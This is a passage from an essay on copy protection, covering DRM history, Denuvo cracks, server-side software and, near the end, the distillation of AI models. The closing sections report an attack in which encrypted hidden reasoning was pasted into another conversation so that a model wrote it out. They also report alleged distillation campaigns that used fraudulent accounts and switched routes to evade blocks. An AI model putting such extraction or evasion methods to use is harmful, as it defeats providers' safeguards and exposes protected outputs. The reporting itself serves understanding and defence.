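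| AACS, all discs to date | April 2006† | February 2007 | About 10 months† | Keys found in software players |
| AACS after first revocation | May 2007 | Days before the discs went on sale | None | Another player's key, held in reserve |
| FairPlay (iTunes songs) | April 2003† | November 2003† | About 7 months† | Song saved after decryption |
| XCP (Sony BMG CDs) | 2005 | At once | None on computers that never ran it | The disc also had to play on ordinary machines |
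| Widevine, weakest grade | In several browsers by 2017 | January 2019† | Unclear | Keys kept in software |

A stronger cipher would have made little difference to any lock in the table except CSS. CSS was the only one with a cipher weak enough to fail by itself, and even there the hackers got in through a licensed player. In most of the other cases, the attackers found the key, the check or the unlocked file on a machine they controlled.

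Renewable keys delayed copying, but only for an owner who could replace them faster than attackers broke them. If the owner changes the keys every R days and attackers need B days to break each new set, the newest releases are safe for B days out of every R. With R at 90, as for AACS, and B at five, they are safe one day in eighteen. If the attackers already have a spare key, B is zero and the newest releases are never safe.

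According to Anderson, pay-television operators fought pirates for most of the 1990s. Each subscriber had a smartcard, a plastic card with a chip that supplied the keys. Pirates took new cards apart and were selling clones within months. Replacing everyone's card cost several dollars per subscriber, and subscriptions usually brought in less than $20 a month, so the operators didn't want to replace the cards more than once a year. By mid-1995 the main British satellite broadcaster, Sky, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards.

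The operators then found ways to change the system without issuing new cards. They broadcast messages that the cards ran as small programs, and if a clone calculated a different result from a genuine card, it ended up with the wrong keys. They also hid features in new cards and switched them on later. Both methods shortened R. To lengthen B, they built secret algorithms into the chip's circuits, so that a pirate had to trace thousands of components instead of reading out a program. Only a handful of laboratories could then attack the cards, and the operators hired many of these as consultants and watched the rest. Lawsuits and prosecutions also helped by dealing with the main commercial pirates.

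If every player has its own key, the licensing authority can shut out one machine without affecting the rest. Copies of a software player shared their keys, so when the AACS authority blacklisted the keys of two popular programs in 2007, all their users had to install an update before new discs would play. Even with unique keys, somebody who has found a way into one machine can usually use the same method on another of the same model.

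Anderson thinks frequent updates, as with Microsoft's moving code, can work moderately well if the people maintaining them are capable and motivated, which very often they aren't. All three features protect future releases, so they suit a studio with new films every week, or a broadcaster showing a boxing match that few people will pay for the next day. They do little for the owner of a single valuable file, such as a set of model weights.

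### Copies that never had a lock

Films often leaked before any customer had a disc to crack. *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process* (Byers, Cranor and colleagues, 2003) studied 312 films that had been in the American box-office top 50 between January 2002 and June 2003. It found 285 copies, covering 183 of the films, on file-sharing networks and looked for signs of where each copy had come from. Some showed a microphone that an editor would have cropped out, or a production counter running in the corner. Others carried a caption saying that the disc was for critics or awards judges.

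They concluded that industry insiders had leaked 77% of the copies, counting as an insider anyone who handled the film before the public could buy it, including projectionists and DVD factory workers. Of the films already out on DVD, only 5% first appeared after the DVD's release date on a site that indexed file-sharing networks. For the other 95%, even a perfect lock on the shop-bought disc would have come too late to prevent the first leak.

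The figures are limited because the researchers inferred the source of each copy from what they could see in it and studied only eighteen months of popular films. A poor early copy may also have left people wanting a better one from the finished disc. Still, the Hulk case shows how ordinary a leak could be. An unfinished version of Universal's film began circulating two weeks before its release in June 2003. An employee of an advertising firm working on the film had passed a tape to a friend, who gave it to the man who put it online.

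A similar leak in pay television unlocked more than one title. Someone bought a second-hand PC, looked through its hard disk out of curiosity and recovered deleted files containing an operator's complete subscriber management system, including the master keys. Enthusiasts used these to write software that imitated a subscriber's card and ignored the operator's commands to switch off.

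## What was a delay worth to the owners?

Game publishers pay for locks that they expect crackers to break, because a heavily marketed game earns most of its money within a few weeks of release. A lock that fails after three months may already have protected most of those sales. The broadcaster selling a boxing match needed a lock that held for one evening. A lock only has to last through the period when the file is worth most. The value of the delay depends on how fast the file's value falls and on how many of the people who take free copies would otherwise have paid.

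PC games are a good place to measure what a delay was worth, because many of the biggest releases since 2014 have used the same copy protection, Denuvo, and it has lasted much longer in some games than in others.

### How Denuvo works

Denuvo Anti-Tamper comes from an Austrian company of the same name, which the security firm Irdeto bought in 2018. It first appeared in the football game *FIFA 15* in September 2014. A customer activates a protected game online the first time it starts, as with Windows XP. The activation lasts until the hardware or software changes, and each customer gets a limited number of activations. While the game runs, Denuvo keeps checking that the game is still on the approved machine.

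Denuvo's checks are much harder to remove than those of older activation schemes. It converts parts of the game's code into instructions for an invented processor, and a small program inside the game, called a virtual machine, imitates that processor. A cracker using a debugger sees the virtual machine running and has to decipher the invented instructions before reaching the game's code. In September 2026 the cracking group RUNE stripped the protection from *Assassin's Creed Mirage*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands*, the group removed 200 Denuvo virtual machine cores, and the main program file shrank from 496 megabytes to 102.

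Denuvo slows crackers down, but it doesn't solve the trusted client problem, since everything the game needs is still on the customer's PC. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* notes that someone with middling skills could get past an old disc check in an afternoon. Cracking Denuvo takes a rare mix of skill, stubbornness and free time, usually from someone unpaid.

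### Twelve years of holding and failing

The table follows Tom's Hardware's history up to early 2026.

| Period | How long new games typically held | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month | Crackers were new to Denuvo |
| 2016 to 2017 | Up to about a year and a half | Denuvo upgraded its protection |
| 2017 | Often less than a day | Crackers caught up |
| 2018 | Weeks or months | Denuvo added VMProtect, another tool for disguising code |
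| 2019 | Short again | Crackers got through the new layer |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most never fell, and the rest fell long after release | Apparently only two people were cracking it |
| Early 2026 | Hours, for some major releases | Crackers attacked the machine underneath the game |

The dates are rough, because they come mostly from crackers' announcements and hobbyists who track them. The year and a half is probably too long, because by general accounts a group called CPY had cracked *Rise of the Tomb Raider* and a few other games by August 2016.

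The drought in Denuvo cracks from 2020 to 2025 probably had as much to do with how few people were trying as with the quality of the lock, as was true of the DVD lock. Tom's Hardware could identify only two active crackers in those years, Empress and later voices38. voices38 cracked *Doom: The Dark Ages*, which was, according to TechSpot, the first major Denuvo release of 2025 to be cracked. Publishers benefited from the drought whatever its cause, but they could not count on it lasting.

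It ended in December 2025, when a collective called MKDev released a demonstration for *Persona 5 Royal*. MKDev left the game almost unchanged and used a hypervisor, a program that runs underneath the operating system and controls the information it receives. When Denuvo checks the machine's identity, the hypervisor intercepts the check and returns a result that passes. The gaming press calls this a bypass and uses "crack" only for a change to the game itself. MKDev published an explanation of the method, and others adapted it to new games. A pirated copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared one hour after release, and one of *Crimson Desert* circulated on its launch day.

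Users have to weaken their computer's security more to run a bypass than to run a crack. Early bypasses required them to switch off nearly all of Windows' low-level security and install a hypervisor written by strangers, which could read anything on the computer. Some well-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry them at first. By April 2026, users only had to turn off one memory protection and briefly disable the check on drivers.

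On 26 April 2026 a Reddit thread claimed that every Denuvo game had a crack or a bypass. The wording quoted by GamingOnLinux (2026) excludes virtual-reality games. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* adds that the list never covered games that need an online server, such as massively multiplayer games, so the claim concerns games that a person can play alone and offline. The tally is the pirates' own, and some titles had only a bypass.

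Within days, users reported that the publisher 2K had added a check to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns* that required the games to contact Denuvo's server every 14 days, instead of only at activation. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* explains why this would defeat the bypass. The hypervisor can fake information about the PC, but it can't produce a reply that only the server can give. A cracker who changes the game's code can still delete the check. Paying customers can lose access if they travel without a connection or if the server goes down. Insider Gaming relayed a complaint that the shop pages did not clearly tell buyers about the check, and asked 2K whether it was permanent.

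On 5 and 6 September 2026, crackers released cracks for six Denuvo games from earlier years in about 24 hours, according to Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours*. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* reports that Irdeto sued voices38 later that month. DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the bypasses, reportedly disbanded soon afterwards, but voices38 and RUNE kept releasing cracks.

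In October Denuvo shipped an improved version with *Star Wars: Galactic Racer*, and at first the usual bypass did not work. GSMinfo's *Microsoft разрабатывает новую систему защиты для Windows 11* reports that a better bypass appeared by the end of the month and a full crack in November. The protection on another new game, *Phantom Blade Zero*, failed less than a month after release. As of late November 2026, then, a publisher who buys Denuvo can hope for a few hours to a few weeks of protection. Microsoft has announced a Windows feature for 2027 that would let a program refuse to run on a PC whose security settings are off, which could make the bypass harder to use. Denuvo has not said that it will adopt the feature.

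### What an early crack cost

*Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, a paper by William Volckmann in *Entertainment Computing*, estimates what these delays were worth. Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Crackers broke some of them almost at once and others late or never.

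A simple comparison of cracked and uncracked games could mislead, because crackers might prefer games that were going to sell well, or badly, anyway. Volckmann argued that the date of a crack is close to random, because it depends on whether somebody with the right skill happens to break the copy protection. If so, the revenue of games that are still protected can be used to estimate what a cracked game would have earned without the crack. The gap between that estimate and the cracked game's actual revenue, added up over the weeks after the crack, is the revenue lost to copying.

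Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost about 20% of revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. After twelve weeks the loss was close to zero, since most games had few sales left to lose by then. Heise online's *Games* reports a mean loss of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks, while Slashdot gives an overall average of 19%.

These figures fit a simple formula:

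revenue lost = d × S(T)

Here T is the week of the crack, S(T) is the share of the game's revenue still to come at that point, and d is the fraction of those later sales that free copies displace. The loss halves twice, from 20% to 5%, in the five weeks from week one to week six. If d is the same whenever the crack comes, the revenue still to come must also halve about every two and a half weeks. The table applies this rate to a game that would have earned $100 million without a crack.

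| Week of the crack | Revenue lost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | Volckmann's estimate |
| 3½ | $10 million | Calculated |
| 6 | $5 million | Volckmann's estimate |
| 8½ | $2.5 million | Calculated |
| 12 | About $1 million | Calculated (Volckmann found close to zero) |

DRM that lasts six weeks instead of one saves this publisher $15 million. Another year of protection would save at most $5 million more. DRM that is bypassed within an hour saves nothing. The 2026 bypasses may have cost publishers less than Volckmann's figure suggests, though, because they were risky to install, and his sample ends three years before the first of them.

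A 20% loss is a share of the sales the publisher would have made without piracy, not the share of pirates who would have paid. If a million people would have bought a game and 200,000 of them download it instead, the publisher loses 20% of its sales. If another 1.8 million people who would never have bought it also download it, only one download in ten is a lost sale. Volckmann's method measures the missing sales directly, so it doesn't depend on how many people pirated the game.

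### What reviews and player counts can show

Publishers rarely release weekly sales, so Volckmann used two stand-ins for them, the number of Steam reviews and the number of people playing. These work fairly well because Steam accepts reviews only from accounts that have the game and counts only people who play through Steam, so pirates hardly appear in either figure. If reviews and player numbers fall faster after a crack, the most likely reason is that fewer people are buying the game.

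The stand-ins don't capture prices, because a customer who waits for a half-price sale leaves one review, the same as a customer who pays in full on the first day. If publishers react to a crack by cutting the price sooner, the true loss is larger than the estimate. The stand-ins also exclude consoles and other PC shops. The estimate is therefore a percentage of Steam revenue, and a game that earns most of its money on consoles loses a smaller share of its total.

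Players may also review a game because of its copy protection. A Rotterdam School of Management study, which RSM's *Studie* summarises, suggested that people rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it. This would distort Volckmann's results only if such reviewing changed when a game was cracked, for instance if angry customers stopped posting once the protection was pointless.

The assumption that cracks were randomly timed is also open to doubt. Games from 2017 and 2019 tended to be cracked early, while games from 2020 to 2022 tended to stay uncracked, so the comparison is partly between different years. People spent unusually heavily on games during the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021. Unless the estimate fully allows for this, some of the uncracked games' better sales may have come from the pandemic rather than the DRM.

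The study's biggest limitation is that all 86 games had Denuvo. It measures what a publisher loses when Denuvo is cracked, not whether the publisher was right to buy it. If Denuvo drove some customers away from the start, cracked and uncracked games both lost those sales, so comparing them doesn't show that loss.

There is some evidence that Denuvo slows games down. RUNE's cracked version of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* ran 15% faster on average than the original, and its slowest moments were 76% faster, although this was one game on one PC. Denuvo has long denied that it affects performance. Publishers also pay a fee, which some reports describe as monthly, per activation, or both. For a game with $100 million in expected sales, a six-week lock would save enough to cover a large fee. For a small game expected to earn $1 million, it would save about $150,000, which could easily be less than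 the fee.

Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after about three months with minimal losses. Some publishers were already removing it. Capcom took it out of *Resident Evil Village*, and Square Enix often disables it after six months. Publishers usually removed it after a crack had appeared or players had complained, and removal may also end the fees. The publishers of *Doom Eternal* and *Devil May Cry 5* dropped it on or around release day, which is earlier than Volckmann's conclusion supports.

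### When removing the lock raised sales

In music, removing DRM increased sales. The four largest record companies, which controlled over 80% of the market, gave up DRM at different times. EMI dropped it from its whole catalogue in 2007, while Sony, Universal and Warner did not finish until 2009. For about two years, buyers could get EMI's songs without DRM but most of the other companies' songs only with it.

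In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, Zhang (2014) used this gap as an experiment. She collected monthly sales for 5,864 albums by 634 artists from 1992 to 2011, then compared how sales of EMI's albums and similar albums from the other companies changed after 2007. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced all four companies alike, such as the recession or the growth of iTunes.

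Digital sales of EMI's music rose by 10%. Sales of albums that had sold poorly rose by 30%, or by 40% in the version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* published in *Management Science*, while sales of bestselling albums did not rise.

Zhang's explanation is that people discover unfamiliar music by sharing it. People already know from the radio whether they like a famous singer's hits, but a little-known jazz record may find a buyer only if a friend passes on a song, and a lock makes that harder. To rule out the simpler explanation that an unlocked song is worth more because it plays on any device, she looked at artists such as Al Green, who had released albums with both EMI and another company. The other company's albums kept their locks and were no more useful than before, but they should still sell better if people were discovering the artist through unlocked EMI songs.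 Sales did rise, but only for the lower-selling albums.

EMI might also have differed from its rivals in ways that aren't in the data. Zhang therefore relies most on comparing EMI's own popular and obscure albums, since any company-wide change would affect both.

Volckmann and Zhang seem to disagree about whether locks help because they studied different situations. A game with Denuvo has no unlocked version until somebody cracks it, so the lock is all that stops people from copying it. EMI's songs were already out on unlocked CDs, so its lock kept hardly any of them off the file-sharing networks and EMI lost little by removing it. The most expensive games are also more like bestselling albums than obscure ones, because their publishers advertise heavily and don't need pirates to tell people that the game exists. A small studio's unknown game may be more like Zhang's jazz records.

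### Copies that brought in customers

Conner and Rumelt had explained much earlier, in *Software Piracy: An Analysis of Protection Strategies* (1991), how an owner might gain from illegal copies. Many programs are more useful when more people have them, which economists call a network effect. An office that uses a common word processor can exchange files with its suppliers and hire staff who already know the program. A pirate who uses the program adds to the network as much as a paying customer does.

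An example shows how this can raise profits. Suppose a program has 1,000 potential users. Of these, 400 work for firms, and each firm will pay $200 for a copy plus 20 cents for every person who uses the program. The other 600 are students, who would pay very little. The seller has to charge everyone the same price.

| | Lock that nobody can break | No lock, and only students copy |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 1,000 |
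| Most that a firm will pay per copy | $280 | $400 |
| Revenue | $112,000 | $160,000 |

The students pay nothing, but their use of the program makes it worth $120 more to each firm. The seller earns more than it would with the lock as long as fewer than 30% of the firms also copy the program. At 30%, it sells 280 copies at $400 for $112,000, the same as with the lock. Without a network effect, the students' copies would not raise the price, and the seller would lose revenue on every firm that copied.

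Takeyama reached a similar result in 1994 and showed that in some cases the seller and the users are all better off than they would be with perfect protection. Copying lets a seller who can set only one price charge a lot to those who value the program while others get it free.

These models show only that something can happen. Givon, Mahajan and Muller (1995) tried to measure the effect, using British sales of spreadsheets and word processors from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Nobody had counted the illegal copies, so they estimated the number from the number of PCs in use and programs sold, using a model of how a new product spreads by word of mouth. They concluded that six out of every seven users had a pirated copy, and that these users had influenced more than 80% of the people who bought the program. The second figure depends heavily on the model, since sales data don't show who recommended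 the program.

The theory applies best to a new product competing to become the standard. Once almost everyone uses a program, another pirate adds little to the network and may be a lost sale. Microsoft's behaviour fits this pattern. It sold Word and Excel for years with little effective copy protection, and introduced compulsory activation for ordinary customers only around 2001, when Windows and Office already dominated. Bill Gates reportedly told students in 1998 that if people in China were going to steal software, he wanted them to steal Microsoft's.

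Films and songs have weaker network effects, but a free copy can still work as a sample. Most of the research Zhang reviews finds some loss in music sales from file sharing, but several studies that measured file sharing directly found no significant effect.

### Did owners lose their place in the market?

People copied business software on a huge scale for decades. BSA, a trade association of software companies, estimated that 43% of the programs installed on the world's PCs were unlicensed in 2009 and 37% in 2017, when the figure was 15% for the United States and 66% for China. BSA's members had a reason to want a high number, and BSA measured unlicensed copies indirectly, by estimating how many programs people had installed and subtracting the number sold. But nobody seriously disputes that unlicensed copies were common.

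Microsoft, which perhaps had the most to lose from piracy, grew despite it. By general accounts its yearly revenue rose from about $58 billion in 2009 to about $90 billion in 2017, and Windows stayed on the great majority of PCs. Lotus, which sold the dominant spreadsheet of the 1980s, and WordPerfect, which sold the dominant word processor, both lost their lead to Microsoft, whose programs people copied just as freely. Copying affected all three firms, so it does not explain why Microsoft won.

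The music industry lost a much larger share of its income. American record sales fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $7.7 billion in 2009, according to the industry association figures that Zhang cites. The association blamed piracy, but part of the fall happened because online shops let people buy one song instead of a whole album. Whatever piracy's share of the fall, 47% in ten years is far more than the 20% that an early crack cost a game, or the 5% of revenue that Sky was losing to pirate cards in 1995.

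Sales later recovered, mostly through streaming subscriptions, and by general accounts passed $17 billion in 2023. But the $14.6 billion earned in 1999 is worth about $27 billion in 2023 money, so the industry was still earning less than two-thirds of its peak.

The leading record companies hardly changed. Universal bought EMI's record business in 2012, which left three large companies instead of four, and by most counts those three still hold around two-thirds of the market. Having pirated songs did not make anyone a rival record company. The labels still had the contracts with artists, the back catalogue and the legal right to sell it, so anyone who wanted to run a lawful music service had to come to them. Copying also did not stop new music from appearing. Zhang cites research by Joel Waldfogel that found little sign of a decline in the quantity or quality of new recordings.

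Most copiers in these cases were customers who wanted to use the product without paying. Very few were competitors who wanted to build a business on it, and those who tried had to hide. The record is therefore less reassuring for a developer who mainly fears that a rival company or a foreign government will obtain its model weights than for one who worries about lost subscriptions. How long a delay would need to last also depends on how quickly newer models make the stolen one obsolete.

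Counterfeiters were the closest thing the owners had to rivals. The fake copies of Office that Microsoft found in Germany were worse for the company than ordinary piracy, because the buyers had paid someone else for the software. But those buyers were still using Office, and only Microsoft could develop the next version.

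## Did keeping the program on the owner's servers work better?

2K's games had to contact a server every 14 days, but only for permission to run, because the whole game was already on each customer's PC. Online e-mail runs on the server, so a user who cuts the connection has no program to crack.

### Permission from a server

A cracker can beat a licensing server by deleting the part of the program that contacts it, or by leaving the program alone and running a small imitation server that returns the expected reply. A careful vendor makes imitation harder by signing the real server's replies with a secret key kept on its own computers. But the code that checks the signature is on the customer's machine, so a cracker can remove that too.

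Microsoft's activation system for large customers was fairly easy to imitate. From Windows Vista onwards, a large company could run an activation server on its own network, and each PC had to renew its activation there every 180 days. Programmers reportedly worked out the messages that the PCs and server exchanged, then wrote imitation servers small enough to run on the PC being activated.

In 2010 the French publisher Ubisoft tried to make its games harder to play without its server. *Assassin's Creed II* required a constant connection, even for solo play, and stored saved games on Ubisoft's computers. Slashdot's *The Awful Anti-Pirate System That Will Probably Work* quoted an article predicting that hackers would find this far harder to get around, because the code for saving and loading depended on a remote server.

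Pirate sites announced cracks within days of the release in March, but according to Slashdot's *Ubisoft's DRM Cracked*, people could start these copies and then got stuck partway through. GameSpot's *PC Assassin's Creed II stumbles on Ubisoft DRM server snafu* reported that Ubisoft claimed every pirated version was incomplete, which was probably true at that point. By general accounts, the game needed certain values from the server at certain points in the story, and paying players recorded these values and pooled them to build an imitation server. In April, a group called Skid Row released a crack that removed the need for a connection. Tom's Hardware's *Ubisoft's DRM for Assassin's Creed II is Cracked* mentions other cracks that imitated Ubisoft's servers.

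The lock had held for about six weeks. If Volckmann's later figures for Denuvo apply here, that was long enough to avoid most of the loss from an early crack. But the lock also kept some paying customers from logging in when Ubisoft's servers were overloaded, and TechPowerUp later reported that three Ubisoft games would be unplayable during planned maintenance.

Publishers sometimes claimed that a licensing server did more than check licenses. In 2013 the developers of the city-building game *SimCity* said that it needed a constant connection because servers ran part of the simulation. According to press reports at the time, players found that the game ran for about twenty minutes after they cut the connection. One player removed the time limit, and the publisher, Electronic Arts, released an offline mode a year later.

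Blizzard kept part of *Diablo III* (2012) on its own servers, which decided where monsters appeared, how they fought and what they dropped. A pirate who copied the disc got the pictures and sounds but very little to do. Programmers started writing a substitute server before the game went on sale, but by general accounts it stayed incomplete for years. In 2013 Blizzard released a console version that ran without a connection, which meant putting the missing part on a disc.

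### What owners gained by keeping the program

Keeping the program on the owner's servers has prevented piracy best in business software. Salesforce has sold its program for keeping customer records as an online service since 1999, and took in about $38 billion in the year to January 2025. Nobody seems to have circulated a cracked copy, because customers never had a copy of the program. Customers can still share a login, but Salesforce can detect this and stop it.

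People often cite Adobe as a similar success, although it relies mostly on a licensing server. In 2013 it announced that it would sell new versions of Photoshop and its other design programs only by subscription. The programs still run on the customer's computer and occasionally contact Adobe to confirm payment, and crackers still remove the check. Adobe's yearly revenue reportedly dipped from $4.4 billion in 2012 to $4.1 billion in 2013, then passed $21 billion in 2024. It's hard to say how much of that growth came from reduced piracy, because photographers could now start for about $10 a month instead of paying around $700 at once, and Adobe also sold many other products. More recently it added features that run on its own servers, such as filling in part of a picture from a written request, and these don't work in a cracked copy without an Adobe account.

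Online games benefited from keeping part of the program on the company's servers. *World of Warcraft*, in which thousands of people share one world, had about 12 million subscribers at its peak in 2010. Anyone could copy the program on the player's PC, but it was of little use without the servers, so its publisher, Blizzard, eventually made it a free download.

Streaming is a weaker case, since every song and film still reaches the subscriber's device, but the service keeps the catalogue and the accounts. A subscriber can save one song or film, but saving a hundred million songs and keeping the collection up to date is far more trouble. By 2023 streaming brought in 84% of American record companies' revenue, according to their trade association. Control over accounts also let Netflix begin charging households that shared a password with others in 2023. Its subscriptions rose from about 230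 million to about 300 million by the end of 2024, though new shows and cheaper plans with advertising also contributed.

A few companies tried to run whole games on their servers and send players only the video. Google's Stadia, the best-known attempt, closed in January 2023 after about three years. It had attracted too few customers, and there is no sign that cracking contributed.

### Servers rebuilt from the outside

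Programmers who wanted to play without Blizzard's servers wrote their own server software. They recorded the traffic between a genuine copy of the game and a genuine server, worked out what each message meant, and wrote a program that replied the same way. A project called bnetd did this from 1998 for Battle.net, the service through which players of Blizzard's earlier games found opponents. Bnetd did not check for a valid serial number as Battle.net did, so people with pirated copies could play online too.

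*World of Warcraft* was harder to copy, because much of the game existed only on the server. The player's PC stored a monster's picture, but only the server stored the chance that it would drop a particular sword. Fans had estimated many of these figures for their own use, with add-on programs that reported what players found. If 10,000 kills produced 37 swords, the chance was about 0.37%, give or take a sixth of that figure. With enough observations, people writing a substitute server could get close to Blizzard's numbers without seeing its code.

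The substitutes were good enough to play on, but they took few customers away. Nostalrius, a free fan-run server that recreated the game as it had been around 2006, had about 150,000 active players when its operators closed it in April 2016 under legal threat from Blizzard. That was less than 3% as many as the 5.5 million subscribers Blizzard had last reported. Nostalrius also offered an old version of the game that Blizzard didn't sell until 2019.

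### Code taken from the company's own network

In 2003 a young German hacker broke into the network of the American games studio Valve and copied the source code of *Half-Life 2*. The code spread online about a year before the game was finished. In 2013 hackers stole source code for Acrobat and part of Photoshop from Adobe, a few months after the company announced its move to subscriptions. In 2021 somebody published most of the source code of the video service Twitch after a server configuration error exposed it.

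Insiders could take files without breaking in. American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres between 2022 and 2023. They said he pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

None of the three companies that lost source code seems to have lost its market as a result. *Half-Life 2* sold millions of copies, and nobody built a second Twitch. A thief with Twitch's code would still have needed its data centres, staff and audience, and no lawful business could openly use the code. These cases may make theft look less serious than it is, because companies don't always discover or disclose thefts. Stolen model weights are also easier to use than Twitch's code, because a thief needs much less besides the file.

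### Copying the answers

A company can keep a program on its own servers and still have a competitor collect the results it sends out. In late 2010 Google suspected that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results. Google's engineers planted about 100 nonsense queries, each with an unrelated page as the top result, and searched for them on Google from home using Microsoft's browser. Within weeks Bing returned the planted page for between seven and nine of them. Microsoft replied that Bing learned from what its customers clicked on, as one signal among a thousand.

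Distillation uses collected answers more thoroughly. Like the authors of a substitute game server, the distiller estimates hidden numbers from visible behaviour, but training does the estimating automatically. The developer sends the original model, called the teacher, a large number of questions and saves each question x with its reply y. The new model, the student, has weights w, and at first it gives the teacher's reply only some small probability P. Training nudges w to reduce

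loss = −log P(y | x, w)

averaged over all the saved pairs. If the student would give the teacher's reply 1% of the time, the loss is 4.6. At 50% it is 0.7, and at 100% it is zero. This is ordinary fine-tuning with the teacher's replies as the examples. The student ends up with different weights from the teacher's, and perhaps a different architecture. It is likely to imitate the teacher best on the kinds of question in the collection.

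A model trained on another model's replies learns more if they include the reasoning. The answer to a mathematics problem is one number, but the steps show how to reach it. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, so developers now hide most of it. OpenAI sends the hidden reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it.

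Attackers read these blocks without breaking the encryption by putting a block from one conversation into another and asking the model there to write out its contents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a test from July 2026 in which researchers gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the companies acknowledged the problem, the researchers could no longer make the attack work.

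### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled its models. Anthropic made much more specific accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used services that resell access.

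In June Anthropic wrote to two American senators about Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports an alleged 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers. The table gives the largest counts from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

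| Accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Instructed Claude to write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen on it |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed some customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with some users of coding tools |
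| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Recorded Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

If the allegation against Moonshot is true, some people who thought they were using its Kimi model were reading Claude's answers. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying saved conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax of setting up a resale service through a shell company to collect such conversations.

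On 30 September OpenAI followed with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about attempts to extract hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI saw a surge of 16,000 such requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It linked a core group of the operators to Moonshot but wasn't sure that all of them were working together, and it noted that the requests did not necessarily succeed.

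The American government made similar claims. *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (Gokce, 2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. According to Anthropic's September report, however, the vast majority of the requests that Moonshot relayed went to Opus, a different model. The report mentions an attempt to target Fable only in Zhipu's case. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory naming six companies. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the companies allegedly switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them, and tested whether the provider had altered a model's behaviour to thwart them.

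Anthropic's evidence that the developers used Claude is fairly detailed. In February it said that data attached to the requests had led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. But nobody outside Anthropic can check these claims. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that no independent body has published server logs, account records or training data. Anthropic also has an interest beyond its own sales, since it supports American limits on chip exports to China and uses distillation as an argument for them.

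The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published its report, and Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. In June, before SenseTime was accused, Tian Feng, formerly of its research institute, told the state-run *Global Times* that the accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

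The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that developers routinely distil their own models. Anthropic objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the use of its outputs to train a rival. Critics find the complaint somewhat ironic, because AI developers trained on other people's work without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

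It is much harder to tell how much the student models gained. Anthropic's own research found that distillation could bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but Anthropic hasn't shown how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may have gained hacking ability this way. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Z.ai of targeting the hacking skills of American models before GLM-5.3's release, and later warned that the model rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking. Z.ai's own training could explain some or all of that ability.

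If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba produced 2,000 tokens (pieces of text, on average a little shorter than a word) at $25 per million tokens, the whole collection would cost about $7.5 million. The token count and price are only illustrative, but developing a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars. The distiller still has to pay for a base model and the chips to train it, and can only copy abilities that another company has already sold to the public.

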